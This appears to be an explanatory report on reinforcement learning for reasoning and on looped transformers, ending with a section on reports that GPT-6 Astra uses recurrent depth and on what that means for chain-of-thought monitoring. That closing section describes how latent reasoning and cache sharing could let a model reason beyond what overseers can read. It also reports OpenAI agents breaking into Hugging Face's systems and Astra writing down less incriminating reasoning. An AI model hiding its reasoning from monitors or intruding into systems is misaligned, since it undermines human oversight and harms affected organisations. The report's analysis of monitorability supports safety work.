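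The ProRL project (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps on a mixture of reasoning tasks. According to Khatri and colleagues, the model found solution strategies beyond those of its base model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar claim for training that follows a planned sequence of problems. Such a sequence could help because a model learns nothing from a problem it fails on every attempt, but it may start to solve that problem occasionally after practising on easier ones.

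In 2026, Cheng and colleagues found that reinforcement learning lowered pass@1024 on some tasks and raised it on others. They trained two models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, on 48,000 mathematics problems for 200 steps, and gave them up to 1,024 attempts at each test problem. Training usually raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1024, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a task that the base models rarely solved, it raised the Qwen model's pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. On a set of programming problems, training on mathematics alone and training on mathematics plus code moved pass@1024 in opposite directions.

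They also compared the methods the Qwen model used before and after training, on 240 questions with 16 attempts each. With equal numbers of attempts, the average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's attempts used a method absent from all 16 of the base model's attempts at that question. In one programming task, all 16 of the base model's attempts compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's 16 attempts used a faster search.

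The base model may already have used these methods occasionally. If it used a method in 5% of its attempts, a sample of 16 attempts would have a 44% chance of missing it. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that training can increase the number of problems solved within a fixed number of attempts just by making rare methods more common, and can reduce that number by making other methods rarer. Their results on BoxNet therefore don't prove that training added a method, but they do refute the idea that training always narrows what a model can solve.

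For long tasks, the distinction between new and existing ability matters less than it seems. Suppose a task has 20 steps that must all succeed. A model that gets each step right half the time completes the task about once in a million attempts, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time completes it in 36% of attempts. Training that improved only the reliability of each step would therefore make the task feasible in practice, even though the base model could already complete it in principle.

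### What the training needs

Training can only reinforce successes that the model actually produces. If a model solves a problem once in ten attempts, a group of 16 attempts has an 81% chance of containing at least one success. If it solves the problem once in a thousand attempts, the chance is below 2%, and almost all the compute spent on the problem is wasted. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that DAPO, a well-known recipe, filters out problems on which every attempt fails. The hardest problems, which a developer would most like the model to learn, then contribute nothing to training.

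A better base model succeeds more often at the start of reinforcement learning, so it has more problems to learn from. Llama 4 Scout's faster progress in experiments by Khatri and colleagues fits this explanation, though a larger model may also learn more from each success. A stall in pretraining could therefore hold back reinforcement learning too.

The other requirement is a reliable way to check answers. Programs can do this easily in mathematics and programming, but they cannot settle whether an essay is insightful or a business plan is wise. Developers can instead use rewards that reflect human preferences, as DeepSeek did in a later stage of R1's training to improve its helpfulness and safety. These rewards measure whether people would like an answer, but people may like an incorrect one.

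Reasoning learned on problems with checkable answers might carry over to other work, but the evidence is mixed. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, training on mathematics consistently improved mathematics. In other areas, including knowledge, planning and general abilities, the results depended on the model and the test. Qwen and Gemma trained on the same problems, yet on many tests one improved and the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming but not every other area.

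Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the methods that training favours. If training on mathematics rewards short derivations, the model becomes more likely to try them in other areas. This helps when a derivation works but hurts when the model needs to go through every case. Imitating written solutions was riskier than reinforcement learning. Gemma got worse in every area outside mathematics after training on solutions written by a larger Qwen model.

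A program can check the answers to many of these tests, including BoxNet and the programming problems. These tests show how well the training transfers to a new subject, but reveal little about work with no clear right answer. In McFadyen and colleagues' HealthBench result, extra reasoning barely improved the medical answers, which suggests that progress on such work may be harder.

Ord expects weak transfer between skills to become more noticeable as reinforcement learning grows. Pretraining on broad text improved thousands of skills that nobody had targeted, whereas reinforcement learning mainly improves the ones developers choose to train. He cites DeepMind's work on Atari games as a precedent, where training a system on one game usually made it worse at learning another. The comparison may be too pessimistic, because language models start with far more general knowledge than those systems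 had. If it holds, developers will have to build problems and checks for each new kind of work, and progress will depend on how quickly they can do that as well as on their compute.

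## Looping layers to add depth

A looped transformer runs the same layers several times within a single forward pass, which adds sequential steps. In the pointer task, a model that looked up one line per layer and looped its 100 layers ten times could follow 1,000 pointers without writing anything. The idea goes back at least to the Universal Transformer of 2018, but until 2025 researchers had tried it mostly on small models.

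### One pass through a looped model

In 2025, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, described a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters, known as Huginn. It predicts a token in four steps:

1. The opening layers (the "prelude") run once and turn the text into vectors, *e*.
2. The model creates a second set of vectors, the state, and fills it with random numbers.
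3. A shared block of layers combines *e* with the current state to produce a new state. It runs *r* times with the same parameters.
4. The closing layers (the "coda") run once and turn the last state into probabilities for the next token.

In symbols, step 3 is sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), where R is the shared block and i counts the loops from 1 to r. Feeding *e* back in at every loop keeps the original text available, so the state doesn't have to store a copy of it.

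Researchers disagree about how necessary this is. When Schwethelm and colleagues removed it from a small model, training failed, with a loss of 7.40 instead of 2.79. But in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) successfully trained looped models with 730 million parameters without it. Adding it raised accuracy from 48% to 55% on BBH, a set of varied reasoning tasks with worked examples in the prompt, but lowered accuracy from 33% to 29% on the MATH-500 problems.

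Huginn has two opening layers, four in the shared block and two closing layers, so it stores only eight. With 32 loops it runs 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers per token, more than the 96 in GPT-3.

Geiping and colleagues used a random number of loops for each training sequence so that the finished model would work at different depths. Backpropagation traces a prediction error back through the layers to find how each parameter should change. The team ran it through only the last eight loops, which kept memory use and compute down.

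The number of loops can also vary from token to token. One rule stops looping when another loop barely changes the predicted probabilities. Under this rule, Huginn averaged 3.5 more loops on moral-scenario questions than on high-school mathematics, and its score on a chat benchmark barely changed.

### Memory saved, compute spent

Looping reduces the number of parameters a model stores for a given depth, but not the compute, because running one layer eight times takes as much arithmetic as running eight different layers once. The table gives figures from Schwethelm and colleagues for models of the same width, with prompts of about 4,000 tokens. It compares an ordinary model with two looped models, one with the same depth and one with about the same number of parameters.

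| | Ordinary model | Eight loops, same depth | Eight loops, same parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers stored | 20 | 6 | 20 |
| Layers run per token | 20 | 20 | 132 |
| Parameters | 1,136 million | 350 million | 1,146 million |
| Memory for weights | 2.55 GB | 0.98 GB | 2.57 GB |
| Compute per token (billion FLOP) | 3.1 | 3.3 | 20.0 |
| Memory per conversation | 0.71 GB | 0.71 GB | 4.71 GB |
| Conversations on one 80 GB chip | 105 | 108 | 16 |

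The memory per conversation holds the vectors that attention reads from earlier tokens. It grows with the number of layers run because each loop produces its own vectors. Geiping and colleagues found that Huginn could overwrite the vectors from earlier loops without doing worse on a chat benchmark or on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Overwriting them would remove much of the extra memory in the last column but none of the extra compute.

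Looping is therefore most useful where memory is scarce, as on a phone. It might also make it easier to move data between chips during training. Geiping and colleagues point out that a looped model does more arithmetic per parameter and so has less data to exchange.

### Huginn and Ouro

Geiping and colleagues trained Huginn on 800 billion tokens of general text, code and scientific writing. The table shows its percentage accuracy with different numbers of loops. All four tests are multiple choice, and guessing scores 25%.

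| Loops | SciQ (science facts) | ARC-Easy (school science) | HellaSwag (everyday situations) | MMLU (exams in many subjects) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.1 | 34.9 | 29.3 | 23.6 |
| 4 | 80.0 | 49.1 | 43.5 | 23.4 |
| 8 | 92.1 | 65.1 | 58.5 | 25.3 |
| 16 | 93.9 | 69.5 | 64.7 | 31.3 |
| 32 | 93.5 | 69.9 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Accuracy rises steeply at first and hardly changes after 16 loops. The early rise exaggerates the value of looping, because stopping after one loop interrupts a calculation that the model learned to spread over many loops.

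A better test is to compare Huginn with an ordinary model that has the same number of parameters. Geiping and colleagues trained one on 180 billion tokens. It solved about 2% of GSM8K problems, while Huginn at the same stage of training solved about 10%. But Huginn used far more compute. They estimate that training it took about as much as training an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters.

Their results include a model of that size, a version of the open model OLMo 2 also trained on 800 billion tokens. It scored 59% on MMLU, compared with Huginn's 31%. Both scored about 28% on GSM8K without written reasoning. Huginn did better on harder mathematics (12.6% against 5.7%) and on the programming test HumanEval (23% against 18%). The two models were trained on different text, so the code and scientific writing in Huginn's training data may explain part of its lead on those two tests.

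Ouro, released in October 2025, was trained on much more text. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. Ouro runs its whole stack of layers up to four times, with no separate opening or closing layers.

After each loop, a small component called a gate estimates the probability that the model should stop there. Suppose it gives 20% after the first loop and 50% after the second. The total probability of stopping by then is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%, so a model set to stop once the total reaches 50% would use two loops. During training, the gate tended to drift towards always using all four loops. Later loops predicted slightly better, so they got more weight in training, which improved them further. Zhu and colleagues countered this by rewarding the gate for spreading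 its probabilities over the four loops. They then trained the gate separately to stop when another loop would lower the loss by less than about 0.005.

The two versions reportedly matched ordinary models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on most benchmarks. Looping saves memory but probably no compute, since with four loops, the larger version uses about as much compute per token as an ordinary model with 10 billion parameters. The comparison models also came from other developers, who used different training text, so the benchmarks can't isolate the effect of looping.

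Nobody outside the leading companies has tested looping at the size of their largest models. Some people say OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses looping, but Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, treats claims about the model's architecture as rumours.

### Preventing runaway states

Looped models have been hard to train because the numbers in the state can grow out of control. In *Parcae*, Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026) traced much of the problem to how each loop carries over the old state. If we ignore the transformer layers, each loop multiplies the old state by a matrix and adds the input. Over eight loops, a part of the state that the matrix multiplies by 1.5 each time grows about 26-fold, while a part multiplied by 0.5 shrinks to 0.4% of its original size.

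In the training runs that failed, the largest factor had reached 1 or more. Prairie and colleagues designed a model, Parcae, in which a formula keeps every factor between 0 and 1. They tested five learning rates. A standard looped model trained successfully only at the lowest, one with extra rescaling steps at the two lowest, and Parcae at all five.

They then compared Parcae with ordinary transformers trained on the same text. On Core, a combined score from many benchmarks, a 770-million-parameter Parcae with eight loops scored 25.1. An ordinary model of that size scored 22.4, and one with 1.3 billion parameters scored 25.5. Parcae nearly matched the larger model but probably used more compute per token, because it runs the middle third of its layers eight times. Each token therefore goes through about 3.3 times as many layers as in an ordinary model of Parcae's size.

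Prairie and colleagues also asked whether it is better to use a fixed amount of compute to train a model of fixed size on more text or with more loops. For a model with 370 million parameters and 3.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP of compute, more text gave a higher Core score, 16.8 compared with 15.2 for looping. At four times the compute, looping scored higher, 20.1 compared with 18.1. They estimate that for every tenfold increase in compute, the best number of loops grows 2.5-fold and the best amount of text grows sixfold.

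Looping is therefore a good use of compute when a model can't get any larger. But developers can usually add parameters too, and Prairie and colleagues left that option out of their comparison.

### What one loop is worth

Schwethelm and colleagues compared looped and ordinary models at equal compute. Every model in their main experiment ran 20 layers per token. The ordinary models had 20 different layers. The looped models had two opening and two closing layers, and made up the other 16 by running eight layers twice, four layers four times or two layers eight times. The researchers trained 116 models, 29 of each of the four kinds, on six compute budgets from 4.6 × 10¹⁷ to 2.15 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

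They then fitted one formula to all the results, a modified version of the Chinchilla law:

L = E + A/(N_once + r^φ × N_rec)^α + B/D^β

N_once is the number of parameters in the layers that run once, and N_rec is the number in the shared block. The part in brackets is the effective size, meaning the size of an ordinary model that would reach the same loss on the same amount of text.

The exponent φ measures how useful repeated runs of a block are compared with separate blocks. If φ were 1, running a block four times would be as good as having four different blocks, and if it were 0, the extra runs would add nothing. The best fit was 0.46, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.53. Repeating the experiment with 18 and 24 layers gave almost the same value.

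For example, an ordinary model with 1 billion parameters in 20 layers has 50 million per layer. A four-loop version of the same width and depth stores eight layers, four used once and four in a shared block. These contain 400 million parameters, or about 410 million including the part that feeds the input back in. The single-use layers contribute 200 million to the model's effective size. The shared block also has 200 million parameters, but running it four times multiplies its contribution by 4^0.46 = 1.89, to 378 million. The looped model is therefore about as good as an ordinary model with 580 million parameters, but training it takes as much compute as training the 1-billion-parameter model because it also runs 20 layers per token.

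At equal compute, looped models had a higher loss than ordinary ones, and the gap grew with the number of loops. It was 0.03–0.06 with two loops, 0.05–0.08 with four and 0.09–0.12 with eight. To see whether the gap would disappear at larger scale, the researchers trained one ordinary and one four-loop model with about 20 times the compute of their largest earlier budget. The gap was 0.061, within the earlier range for four loops.

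φ depends on how the model works and how developers train it. Schwethelm and colleagues traced errors back through only the later loops, a shortcut Geiping and Prairie had also used. This cut training compute per token by about 30%, and they used the saved compute to train on more text. The extra text lowered the loss, but φ fell from 0.45 to 0.38. Each loop had become less useful, probably because the early loops no longer received a good training signal.

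Hyperconnections, by contrast, raised φ to 0.65. They let the model carry two parallel versions of the state between loops and learn how to mix them. With them, the two-loop models matched or beat ordinary ones at some budgets. However, the ordinary models did not have hyperconnections, which might have improved them too, so 0.65 may be too favourable to looping.

The table shows how many different blocks one shared block is equivalent to under each value of φ. A loop would have to add as much as another different block to justify its compute.

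| Times the block runs | φ = 0.38 | φ = 0.46 | φ = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.9 |

The formula is also consistent with Parcae's good results. If developers keep all 20 layers of an ordinary model and run the middle 16 eight times, the effective size rises from 20 layers to 4 + 16 × 2.6, or about 46. The model improves to the equivalent of one 2.3 times as large, but it needs 6.6 times as many layer runs as the original.

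In this formula, looping changes the size penalty but not the data penalty. If that is right, a shortage of text would limit a looped model much as it limits an ordinary one. Zhu and colleagues suggest that looped models are less likely to memorise a limited supply of text because they have fewer parameters. Schwethelm and colleagues did not test this, and strong weight decay already deals with much of the problem in ordinary models.

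### Reasoning with fewer stored facts

A higher loss would matter less if looping specifically improved reasoning. Schwethelm and colleagues cite earlier comparisons at equal compute in which looped models had a higher loss and less factual knowledge but matched or outperformed ordinary models on reasoning tests.

One possible explanation is that storing facts requires parameters, while reasoning requires steps. In controlled experiments by Zhu and colleagues, looped and ordinary models both stored about two bits of knowledge per parameter, so looping did not let a model store more, but it did make the model much better at combining facts, for example to answer a question that depends on several of them.

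Huang and colleagues tested this at larger scale. They trained ordinary models with 730 million and 2.9 billion parameters and a looped model with 730 million, all on 336 billion tokens. The looped model had eight opening layers, a shared block of 12 layers that ran eight times, and eight closing layers, so it ran 112 layers per token, the same number as the larger ordinary model. The table shows accuracy in per cent, using the version of the looped model that did not feed the input back in at each loop. The last column shows how far looping closed the gap between the two ordinary models.

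| Test | Ordinary, 730 million | Looped, 730 million | Ordinary, 2.9 billion | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 29.1 | 62.0 | 64.2 | 94% |
| DROP (questions about a passage) | 31.0 | 39.0 | 40.9 | 81% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 12.8 | 32.8 | 47.6 | 57% |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 39.9 | 47.3 | 54.9 | 49% |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 21.3 | 28.7 | 42.1 | 35% |
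| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 25.2 | 28.6 | 38.8 | 25% |

The larger ordinary model, which took about the same compute to run, was ahead of the looped model on every test in the table. The looped model almost matched it on questions that supplied the facts but was far behind on general knowledge. It closed only a little over half the gap on competition mathematics, even though that also needs many steps.

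Huang and colleagues got better results by looping mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks and uses only a few for each token. Their looped model stored 75% fewer parameters than an ordinary model that used the same training and inference compute. It scored higher on GSM8K and DROP and matched the ordinary model on MATH-500.

In their own tests, Schwethelm and colleagues found no consistent difference in reasoning between looped and ordinary models. Their models were small, and the differences were no larger than those between repeated runs of the same training. On other tests, looping hurt performance less than the overall loss suggested. The fitted φ was 0.58 for factual questions and 0.71 for questions about a passage.

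Whether looping could keep progress going therefore depends on why ordinary scaling had stopped. If larger models no longer fitted in memory, looping could still improve models, especially at reasoning. If compute had become too expensive, developers would have little reason to prefer looping, because the evidence so far shows that an ordinary model usually does at least as well with the same compute. If larger models had stopped getting better at tasks that require many sequential steps, loops could add the missing depth, though a longer chain of thought could too.

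### More loops than in training

Looping would be more valuable if a finished model could keep improving with extra loops, as reasoning models do with longer chains of thought. This has worked on some small, artificial tasks but rarely on ordinary language.

Prairie and colleagues trained models with different average numbers of loops and then tested them with more. In each case, the loss fell quickly at first and levelled off near the average used in training. They fitted this curve:

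L(T) = L∞ + Z × e^(−zT/μ)

T is the number of loops at test time and μ is the average number in training. L∞ is the lowest loss the model can reach through looping, and Z and z are constants. Each loop removes the same fraction of the remaining gap between the loss and L∞. L∞ depends on the model's training, so only further training can lower it.

Too many loops can also make a model worse, a problem researchers call overthinking. In *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested the smaller version of Ouro on five sets of mathematics problems. Its average accuracy rose from 64.5% with two loops to 67.4% with four, the number used in training, then fell to 55.1% with eight.

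They trace the decline to the rescaling steps inside the block. Rescaling only the input to each layer lets the state grow with every loop until the later layers can no longer use it. Rescaling the whole state keeps it within bounds, but it can settle on values that give wrong answers. In a good design, the state would settle on values that give the right answer, and further loops would do no harm.

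To achieve this, Yang and colleagues penalised the model during training when a small change in the state grew larger after another loop. They also varied the number of loops at random. A small model trained this way added four-digit numbers with 100% accuracy at every number of loops tested. Results for Ouro were less complete. The table shows its average percentage accuracy on the five sets of problems.

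| Loops | Original Ouro | After ordinary fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64.5 | 65.3 | 66.9 |
| 4 | 67.4 | 70.5 | 74.2 |
| 8 | 55.1 | 53.0 | 65.6 |

The repair raised the peak and made the decline from extra loops less steep, but eight loops were still worse than four.

A settled state is also the wrong goal for some problems. *LSTM-UT and Bounded Gated Memory for Looped Transformers* (2026) gives the example of a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update at every step by fixed rules. A model that simulates one step per loop has to keep changing its state, so a method that makes the state settle would stop the simulation.

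*Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (October 2026) analyses a looped attention block that solves problems about networks of points and links. With more loops, the block can solve harder problems than those in its training, but only up to a limit that depends on how hard the training problems were and how many loops it used on them.

Whether a looped model can handle longer problems than it was trained on also depends partly on chance. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) describes models trained to add binary numbers and then tested on longer ones. Ordinary transformers consistently failed. Some looped models remained accurate on much longer numbers, while others with the same design collapsed soon after the numbers exceeded the training length. The results still varied widely when the researchers fixed either the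 initial parameters or the order of the training data. A company would find it hard to rely on such a variable method, because it can't afford to repeat a large training run until one works.

Other recent models avoid the collapse but gain little. *dLoop* (2026) combines the two routes by adding loops to a diffusion language model. The researchers trained the model with up to three extra loops. With four and five extra loops, its accuracy on GSM8K was 78.1% and 78.4%, respectively, close to the result with three.

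### Converting a trained model

Companies could try looping sooner if they could add it to existing models without repeating the pretraining. Sean McLeish and colleagues did this in 2025 with small Llama and OLMo models. When Yang and colleagues tested the converted models on their five sets of mathematics problems, the Llama version's average accuracy rose from 15.8% with two loops to 19.6% with eight, and the OLMo version's from 17.6% to 21.6%. They did not test the original models, so we can't tell from these figures whether the conversion made the models better.

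*UpLoop* (October 2026) converts an ordinary model into a looped one by fine-tuning it with gates that control how much each loop changes the result. A version trained with three loops averaged 58.07% across a set of benchmarks. Running it with a fourth loop that reused the third loop's gates raised the average to 58.55%, although some benchmarks did not improve. Training with four loops from the start gave 58.70%, so most of the small gain from a fourth loop did not require further training.

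## Recurrence in frontier models and its cost to monitoring

On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information reported that the model uses recurrent depth, another name for looping. If the report is right, this is the first known use of looping in a leading company's flagship model. The news alarmed safety researchers because developers look for misbehaviour by reading what their models write, and looping lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

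### Reported and confirmed

In *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, Hashim (2026) traces the claim to an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, The Information said the method was similar to the one behind Huginn and that OpenAI was limiting its use to keep the chain of thought readable.

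Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X about four hours later. He wrote that the depth of the "computation graph" of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Depth is the number of computational steps that must happen one after another, presumably within a single forward pass. As Hashim points out, Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. When Transformer asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it back to his post. The section on data and training in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) doesn't mention the architecture.

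Other statements from OpenAI staff are just as hard to interpret. Tomek Korbak, a researcher there, wrote that the day a leading company trains a large recurrent model would be one of the darkest in AI so far, and that "this day is not today". He may have meant that Astra has no loops, or that it has too few to count as a large recurrent model. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes him and treats looping as established, but none of the staff statements it quotes confirms that Astra has loops.

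OpenAI has not published the number of layers in GPT-4, so outsiders can't turn Pachocki's limit into a number for Astra. Astral Codex Ten supposes 120 layers for GPT-4 and 180 for Astra, for illustration. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* guesses that Astra runs three or four loops.

### What looping may have contributed

Even if Astra loops, its results don't show how much looping helps. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits years of research and large investments in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. OpenAI also says it trained the model on more than 100,000 chips, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*. To isolate the effect of looping, OpenAI would have to compare Astra with an otherwise identical model without loops. In the small models that Schwethelm and colleagues trained, running one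 block twice helped only as much as running about 1.4 different blocks.

Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes the method as a way to use less computing power per prompt. Every extra loop adds compute to every token, but the total can still fall if the model writes fewer tokens. For example, if each token takes twice as much compute but an answer needs only a third as many tokens, the answer takes two-thirds of the compute.

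Astra writes shorter chains of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but looping may not be the reason. Raschka thinks it more likely that a stronger model makes fewer mistakes, so it backtracks less and needs fewer tokens. He gives the example of Luna, another GPT-5.6 model, which needs 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance. Neither of these two models is at issue in the dispute about looping.

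### Passing vectors from token to token

A looped transformer still writes a token after every forward pass, so the number of layers it uses per token limits how long it can reason without writing. Other designs carry vectors from one token position to the next in place of text. In Coconut, a method Meta researchers tried in 2024, the model used the last layer's vector directly as its next input instead of choosing a token, so it could take several steps before returning to words. Coconut did better than written reasoning on an artificial logic task but worse on school mathematics.

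The difference in depth is large. The table assumes a model with 100 layers that works through 1,000 positions.

| Design | Most layers in a row without a readable token |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model with a written chain of thought | 100 |
| The same model with all its layers looped twice | 200 |
| Vectors passed across all 1,000 positions | 100,000 |

Some looped models may fall between the last two rows. In an ordinary transformer, attention reads earlier tokens' vectors only from lower layers, so a result can get from the top layer back to the bottom only through the written token. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* points out that Huginn's memory-saving option creates another route, because later loops overwrite the stored vectors of earlier ones, and the next token's first loops can then read them.

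Suppose a model runs ten loops per token but has storage for only five. The sixth loop then overwrites what the first one stored. The first loop on the next token reads the sixth loop's result from the previous token and can continue from it. Each token adds about five loops to the chain, so 1,000 tokens, even if they are meaningless filler, could carry a calculation through about 5,000 loops, although no single token gets more than ten.

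Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether Astra stores its vectors this way. One reader replied that if it did, OpenAI's public statements would border on lying. But Pachocki's post doesn't specify whether his depth figure covers one token or a whole answer. Without that information, a limit on loops per token would mean much less.

### Why nobody loops without end

More loops can give a model more time to think, but limited compute is one obstacle to replacing written reasoning with thousands of loops. With a budget of a million layer runs, a 100-layer model can write 10,000 tokens if it runs its layers once per token, 5,000 if it runs them twice, and only ten if it runs them 1,000 times. Astral Codex Ten argues that some balance between the quality and number of tokens must be best, and that OpenAI presumably found it at a few loops.

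Extra loops also bring diminishing gains. Published models have used fewer loops as they have grown, from an average of 32 in Huginn to four in Ouro and two in Loopie, a 20-billion-parameter model from July 2026. These figures come from a literature summary that an AI model wrote for *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, whose author had not read most of the papers. They suggest that a few loops are currently the best use of compute, though that may not hold for the largest models.

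Models also lack examples of wordless reasoning to learn from. Pretraining text contains many examples of people working through problems in writing, including false starts and corrections, which a model can imitate, but it doesn't record the thoughts they left unwritten. Reinforcement learning could in principle teach the skill by rewarding right answers, but only if the model sometimes produces them. That is hard when the model first receives its own vectors as input, because it has never seen anything like them. Coconut avoided this problem by starting with written solutions and replacing their steps with vectors a few at a time.

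Passing vectors between tokens also makes training slow. In pretraining, the model already has the whole text, so it can predict the next token at every position in parallel. A 4,000-token text takes one forward pass. If the input at each position includes a vector from the last layer at the previous position, each position has to wait for the one before it. The same text then takes 4,000 passes in a row, and most of a large chip's capacity sits idle during each one. Loops within a token avoid most of this delay, since the model can run each loop on all positions together.

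This last obstacle matters less in reinforcement learning, where the model already generates its attempts one token at a time, so passing a vector along adds little delay. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* therefore predicts that recurrent designs will become more practical as developers shift compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning. If pretraining did hit a wall, that shift would probably speed up.

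### What overseers can read

Developers use other AI models to read chains of thought and flag signs of misbehaviour, since there are too many for people to read. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) states that this can be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and answers. Investigators also rely on chains of thought after an incident. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, outside researchers used the agents' written reasoning to work out what had happened.

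*Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) argues that monitoring a model's chain of thought works because models have to write down some of their reasoning on difficult tasks and are bad at leaving things out of it, even when told to. Sheffield and colleagues add that the words probably keep their usual meaning because the model first learned them by predicting ordinary text. None of this applies to a model's internal vectors, which researchers can decode only in part.

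*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, described readable reasoning as a unique but imperfect opportunity for monitoring, since some misbehaviour would still go unnoticed. Pachocki was one of the signatories. Later that year, Korbak listed a move to latent reasoning as one of four threats to readable reasoning. This helps explain the reaction to the Astra report. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He was less worried about Astra itself than about a later model that reasons almost entirely in vectors.

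### Loops compared with extra layers

Several people replied that looping a few times is no worse for monitoring than adding layers. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with a four-layer model that runs its second and third layers three times. The data pass through layers 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 4, so the model is no harder to monitor than an ordinary eight-layer one. Developers have added layers for years without complaint. A looped model might even be slightly easier to monitor, because repeating the same parameters restricts what it can compute.

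At equal depth, this reply seems right. The objection is that loops are easier to add later than layers. A developer who wants a deeper ordinary model has to train one, at great expense, but might be able to train a looped model with three loops and then run it with thirty. Greenblatt compared this to a "dial" that a company could turn up under competitive pressure, perhaps after a little fine-tuning.

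The option to add loops after training looks less dangerous for now, because smaller models have rarely gained from running more loops than they did in training. Huginn could use 64 loops, but its training had occasionally included that many. A company would probably have to plan for many loops from the start, and outsiders would have no way to tell whether it had.

Researchers also disagree about how much depth is too much. Fabien Roger of Anthropic proposed that a model still relies mainly on text if no more than 100,000 operations in a row bypass words. By his count, one forward pass of GPT-3 takes about 400 consecutive operations, so the model could loop 250 times before exceeding that limit. Geoffrey Irving has been asking specialists in the theory of circuits, and he reports that they think a limit on depth helps only if it is very low. He says a limit in the hundreds would be a "fake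 bound". Ordinary frontier models already have around 100 layers, so on this view neither the depth of earlier models nor Pachocki's factor of two is very reassuring.

One estimate suggests that even doubling the number of layers a model runs could matter. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites experiments on open models in which 1.3 times as many layers doubled the length of task that a model could do without written reasoning, measured by how long the task takes a person. If that relation held, twice as many layers would allow tasks about six times as long. The researchers aren't confident in the figure, however, and a repeated layer probably adds less than a new one.

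### Better base models write less down

Overseers are losing some of their ability to monitor models for reasons unrelated to recurrence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to write down incriminating information. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) says that OpenAI's ability to rely on chains of thought is "progressively diminishing". One reason he gives is that better pretraining makes models much smarter even when they write no reasoning. Models are also getting better at controlling what they write, and more of their reasoning is mixed with messages to people and other AI systems, which developers have to supervise.

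Independent tests found that Astra can do more without written reasoning than the other models tested, though each test has a weakness. The UK's AI Security Institute found it by far the best of OpenAI's models at mathematics with no written reasoning, but warned that some of the problems may have been in its training data. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* tested models on long lists of small calculations, asking for only the final value. Astra managed lists about four times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol could, and seven times as long as GPT-4. Some of that lead came from shortcuts that let it guess the result, but on new versions designed to prevent shortcuts, it was still ahead of every other model by about a factor of three.

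This is a larger improvement than one might expect from a model at most twice as deep as GPT-4. Hidden recurrence between tokens could explain it, but so could better use of ordinary layers. Korbak attributes the loss of monitorability to "a jump in intelligence" rather than to the architecture or to training that penalised what the model wrote. *Astra is hard to monitor* considers the decline too large for greater intelligence alone to explain and suspects that something else changed, with looping as one candidate. OpenAI would need to publish comparisons between versions of the model to settle this.

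If OpenAI is right, avoiding loops would not be enough to keep reasoning readable, because any advance that lets a model do more per token, including better pretraining, reduces how much it has to write.

### Whether developers will hold back

OpenAI has a practical reason to limit looping, since its safeguards depend on chains of thought. In the system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI promises not to accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. The card doesn't specify the limit. Pachocki writes that OpenAI will withhold further scaling on its own if necessary. Micah Carroll, who works on safety at OpenAI, expects monitoring to become a bottleneck for responsible developers soon, because a small flaw in a model's aims does more harm as the model becomes more capable.

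Other companies may not make the same choice. If deep looping gave much better results for the same money, a company that refused to use it would fall behind those that did. Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to help set up an industry-wide standard, and Korbak wants the leading companies to jointly commit to never training such models. Carroll warned that rivals might abandon readable reasoning just because they wrongly believed OpenAI already had.

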